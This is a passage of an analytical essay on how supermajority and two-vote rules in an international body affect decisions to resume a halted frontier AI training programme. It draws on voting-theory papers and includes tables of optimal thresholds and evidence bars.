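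This asymmetry, which seems to support a high threshold, disappears when remaining can also become permanent. Moldovanu and Rosar study a rule under which either side wins for good if its share of the vote is large enough, and otherwise the electorate votes again. They take the idea from Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for Brexit, who said before the 2016 referendum that a 52–48 vote to remain would be "unfinished business" but that a two-thirds vote would end the matter. If remaining is best in the long run and voters care enough about the future, this rule prevents the rush to leave at any required margin, because voters no longer expect departure to be inevitable. The choice of threshold then matters much less.

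A halt that became permanent through inertia would be different, because the voters would not have chosen to settle the matter.

Inertia lowers the best threshold. Let s again be the probability that the halt becomes permanent. In the example with evenly distributed support, d(1 − s) then replaces d in the formula. With d at 0.9, the best threshold falls from 76 percent to 70 percent if s is 0.1, and to 57 percent if s is 0.5. Advocates of a high threshold therefore need the halt to be easy to lift, just as advocates of a high evidence bar do.

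### States that share one risk

The voters in both models disagree because the same decision helps some and hurts others. States differ in this way too, but they also face a common danger of unknown size. Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, come closer to that situation. Their committee chooses between two final options, and which is better depends on a fact that nobody knows yet. As long as the members wait, they all keep receiving evidence about it at the same time. They differ in patience and in how much they prefer one option to the other. They can vote for either option or abstain, and the process ends when one option has enough votes.

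Under simple majority, a single very impatient member can make the committee rush. In a committee of five, for example, two delegates might lean towards resumption and two towards a permanent ban, while the fifth wants a quick decision and will join whichever side the latest evidence slightly favours. The two who lean towards resumption fear that one piece of bad news will lead to a permanent ban, so they vote to resume before it can arrive. The other two hurry because they fear that good news will lead to resumption. If a decision takes four votes, the impatient delegate's vote isn't enough for either pair to win, so both pairs can wait for more evidence.

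A supermajority gives less power to unusually patient members than a simple majority gives to impatient ones. One extremely patient member can hold up the decision indefinitely only under a unanimity rule. This supports a moderate supermajority, requiring enough votes that a few hasty members can't decide the outcome, but not so many that one reluctant member can block the decision.

Chan and Suen find that supermajority rules tend to produce too much deliberation, though in one of their examples almost every member prefers that to too little. They don't claim that supermajorities are always better. The paper's published successor, *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018), finds that rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions.

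The rush in this model depends on having two final options. If a body can vote for resumption or for another period of halt, but not for a permanent ban, supporters of resumption don't have to act early to prevent a ban, because they can lose this vote and try again. The argument for a supermajority is therefore weaker for a body that can't make the halt permanent, unless its members fear that inertia will make it permanent anyway.

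### When only a trial produces the evidence

Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, finds that voting biases groups against trying reforms they can learn about only by trying them. Each member either benefits from the reform or doesn't, and can find out which only while the reform is in force. The group can return to the old policy at any time.

Members might hesitate to vote for the reform because a majority that benefits from it could keep it in force even if it turns out to be bad for them, or because a majority could abandon it even if it turns out to be good for them. A lone decision-maker would face neither risk. In one of Strulovici's numerical examples, the reform pays an average of 10 per period to those it suits and nothing to the rest, while the old policy pays everybody 1. A lone decision-maker should try the reform if there is more than a 1 percent chance that it suits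 them. Members of a very large group vote for it only if that chance is above 10 percent, as if they placed no value on learning.

No fixed threshold solves this problem in every case. If continuing the reform requires unanimity, nobody has to fear being stuck with it, but those who benefit can expect to lose it. If abandoning it requires unanimity, those who benefit can expect to keep it, but the others risk being stuck with it. Strulovici shows that a rising threshold can give the best possible result. The group needs few votes to start the trial but more and more to continue it, because the longer a good reform runs, the more members should have found that it suits them.

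A laboratory test gives some reason to doubt that the theoretically best voting rules work in practice. In *Collective experimentation*, Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020) compared simple majority with a rule that prevented voting during the middle stages of a trial. That rule was best in their simple model, but the groups did better under simple majority.

Strulovici's result applies to a training trial that the body can stop, not to an irreversible resumption. It also depends on any news being good. In the main model, a long period without news means few members have benefited, so confidence falls and the threshold should rise. During a training trial, the most important news would be an accident or a failed safety test, so a lack of news would be mildly reassuring.

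Strulovici also considers a version in which news arrives as harm to individual members. The group may then try the reform too little or for too long, because members who have not yet been harmed can outvote those who have. This could happen if cyber attacks hit some countries first. If a catastrophe struck everyone at once, there would be no harmed minority, and the group would not have time to vote again.

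### How a high threshold lowers the evidence bar

A higher voting threshold makes both mistaken and justified resumptions less likely. Suppose a council of 15 states is voting after research has shown that training is safe. Some states might still vote against resuming, for commercial or military reasons. If each state has a 70 percent chance of voting yes, independently of the others, the motion passes 95 percent of the time under a simple majority rule but only 30 percent of the time under a three-quarters rule.

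Delegates deciding today whether to wait should take this into account, because evidence of safety is useful only if the council can act on it. The table shows the bar they should apply in the baseline example. It assumes that they decide on the evidence, that one period of research reveals whether training is safe, and that the council rejects resumption if it is unsafe.

| Rule | Votes needed | Chance that a justified motion passes | Evidence bar today, if there will be only one later vote | Evidence bar today, if the council can vote again every period |
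|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 | 95.0% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Two thirds | 10 | 72.2% | 85.1% | 93.7% |
| Three quarters | 12 | 29.7% | 73.2% | 88.0% |
| Unanimity | 15 | 0.5% | 66.8% | 67.6% |

A delegate who is 80 percent confident that resuming is safe should wait under simple majority rule. Under a three-quarters rule with only one later vote, the same delegate should vote to resume now, before the research is finished. Messner and Polborn's group of three likewise adopted a project early because the unanimity rule made a second chance unlikely.

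The last column assumes that each vote is independent of the others. If the same states vote no every time, a motion that fails once will keep failing, and the bar will be closer to the figure in the single-vote column. A motion to resume today would also face the high threshold, so delegates who had become readier to resume might still lose the vote. The halt could then stay in force even though the delegates who care most about evidence no longer see much point in waiting for it.

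Requiring a supermajority makes it harder to resume training. A body that raises its threshold from one half to three quarters therefore can't treat the risk of a permanent halt as fixed. It has to recalculate that risk, and then the evidence bar that depends on it. A lower threshold wouldn't remove every obstacle, as shown by the whaling vote that would have failed even under a simple majority.

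Expectations about later votes can add to this inertia. Dziuda and Loeper, in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study negotiations in which each agreement stays in force until the parties reach a new one. They find that this makes decisions respond less to changing circumstances, and that parties with very similar preferences can act as if they were far apart. For example, a delegate might favour training this year but expect to oppose it next year if the tests go badly. If stopping training also takes a two-thirds vote, that delegate has a reason to vote no now, because others might not agree to stop later. Dziuda and Loeper find that lowering the supermajority requirement can reduce the inertia.

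The threshold for restoring a halt affects how willing delegates are to lift it. A delegate who knows that a simple majority, or even a third of the members, could stop training again takes less of a risk by voting to resume it. A low threshold for restoring the halt reduces the risk only for steps that a later vote could reverse.

### Lower thresholds for smaller steps

Some steps after a halt would be much easier to undo than others, and Moldovanu and Rosar's reasoning suggests that these should need fewer votes. Let r be the probability that, after a period of training, the body is free to choose again. Otherwise the decision is permanent. In the example with evenly distributed support, d(1 − r)/(1 − dr) then replaces d in the formula. With d at 0.9 and a halt that is easy to lift, the results are:

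| Chance that the body can choose again (r) | Best voting threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 58% |
| 0.99 | 51% |

On these figures, a closely guarded training run in a staged resumption would need little more than a simple majority, while publishing a model's weights would need about three quarters. But the voting model leaves out catastrophe, since the worst outcome for a voter in any period is to receive nothing. A trial that couldn't contain an escape should still get a low r.

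Messner and Polborn reach a different conclusion about reversible projects. They find that the best threshold stays between 63.6 and 75 percent even when the group can probably undo a project later. Their result differs because they require the same supermajority to end a project as to start it. In a large group, this rule makes the first decision hard to change, which encourages members to judge projects by their long-run merits. That difficulty would be a serious defect for frontier training, because states that wanted to stop after a bad test result would need two thirds of the votes. A body that can set a lower threshold for stopping than for starting has less reason to follow their result.

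Supporters of resumption could also manipulate a rule that sets lower thresholds for smaller steps, by dividing one large step into ten small ones and passing each by simple majority. In a related objection to thresholds that change from one vote to the next, Messner and Polborn argue that nobody can determine objectively whether a proposal is new or an old one in another form. A body with a lower threshold for small steps would need to measure each step from the capability level at which the halt began, rather than from the previous step.

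### Voting twice

Requiring two successful votes with a gap between them also protects the option to wait. The economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested a similar process for Brexit, with two referendums at least two years apart and then a 60 percent vote in the House of Commons. Moldovanu and Rosar (2019), in an earlier version of their paper *Brexit*, analyse a rule that requires majorities in two consecutive periods. They find that it generally prevents the self-fulfilling rush to leave without anyone having to calculate the right threshold, but that it can delay a beneficial change.

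In the baseline example, requiring a second vote can achieve the same result as requiring a supermajority. Suppose the delegates ignore the value of waiting and are 80 percent confident that training is safe. With a single vote, they resume at once, which is worth 40. If resumption requires two votes, one period apart, they approve it the first time, learn whether training is safe, and reject it the second time if it is unsafe. The two-vote rule gives them the full value of waiting and learning, which is 72.

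Delegates who already count the value of waiting lose a little under this rule. If they are 98 percent confident, they should resume at once, but the second vote makes them wait, which reduces the expected gain from 94 to 88.2. This loss of 5.8 is smaller than the 32 gained under the rule when delegates are 80 percent confident and neglect the value of waiting.

Requiring a supermajority in both votes makes delay much more likely. In the council of 15, each state votes for a justified resumption with a probability of 70 percent. If the two votes are independent, the chance of winning both is 90 percent under simple majority, 52 percent under a two-thirds rule and 9 percent under a three-quarters rule. Moldovanu and Rosar likewise find that two simple majorities often do better than two supermajorities.

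The gap between the votes has to be long enough for research to produce new evidence. If the delegates learn nothing before the second vote, they will approve resumption on the same evidence, and at 80 percent confidence they will have lost 8 by waiting.
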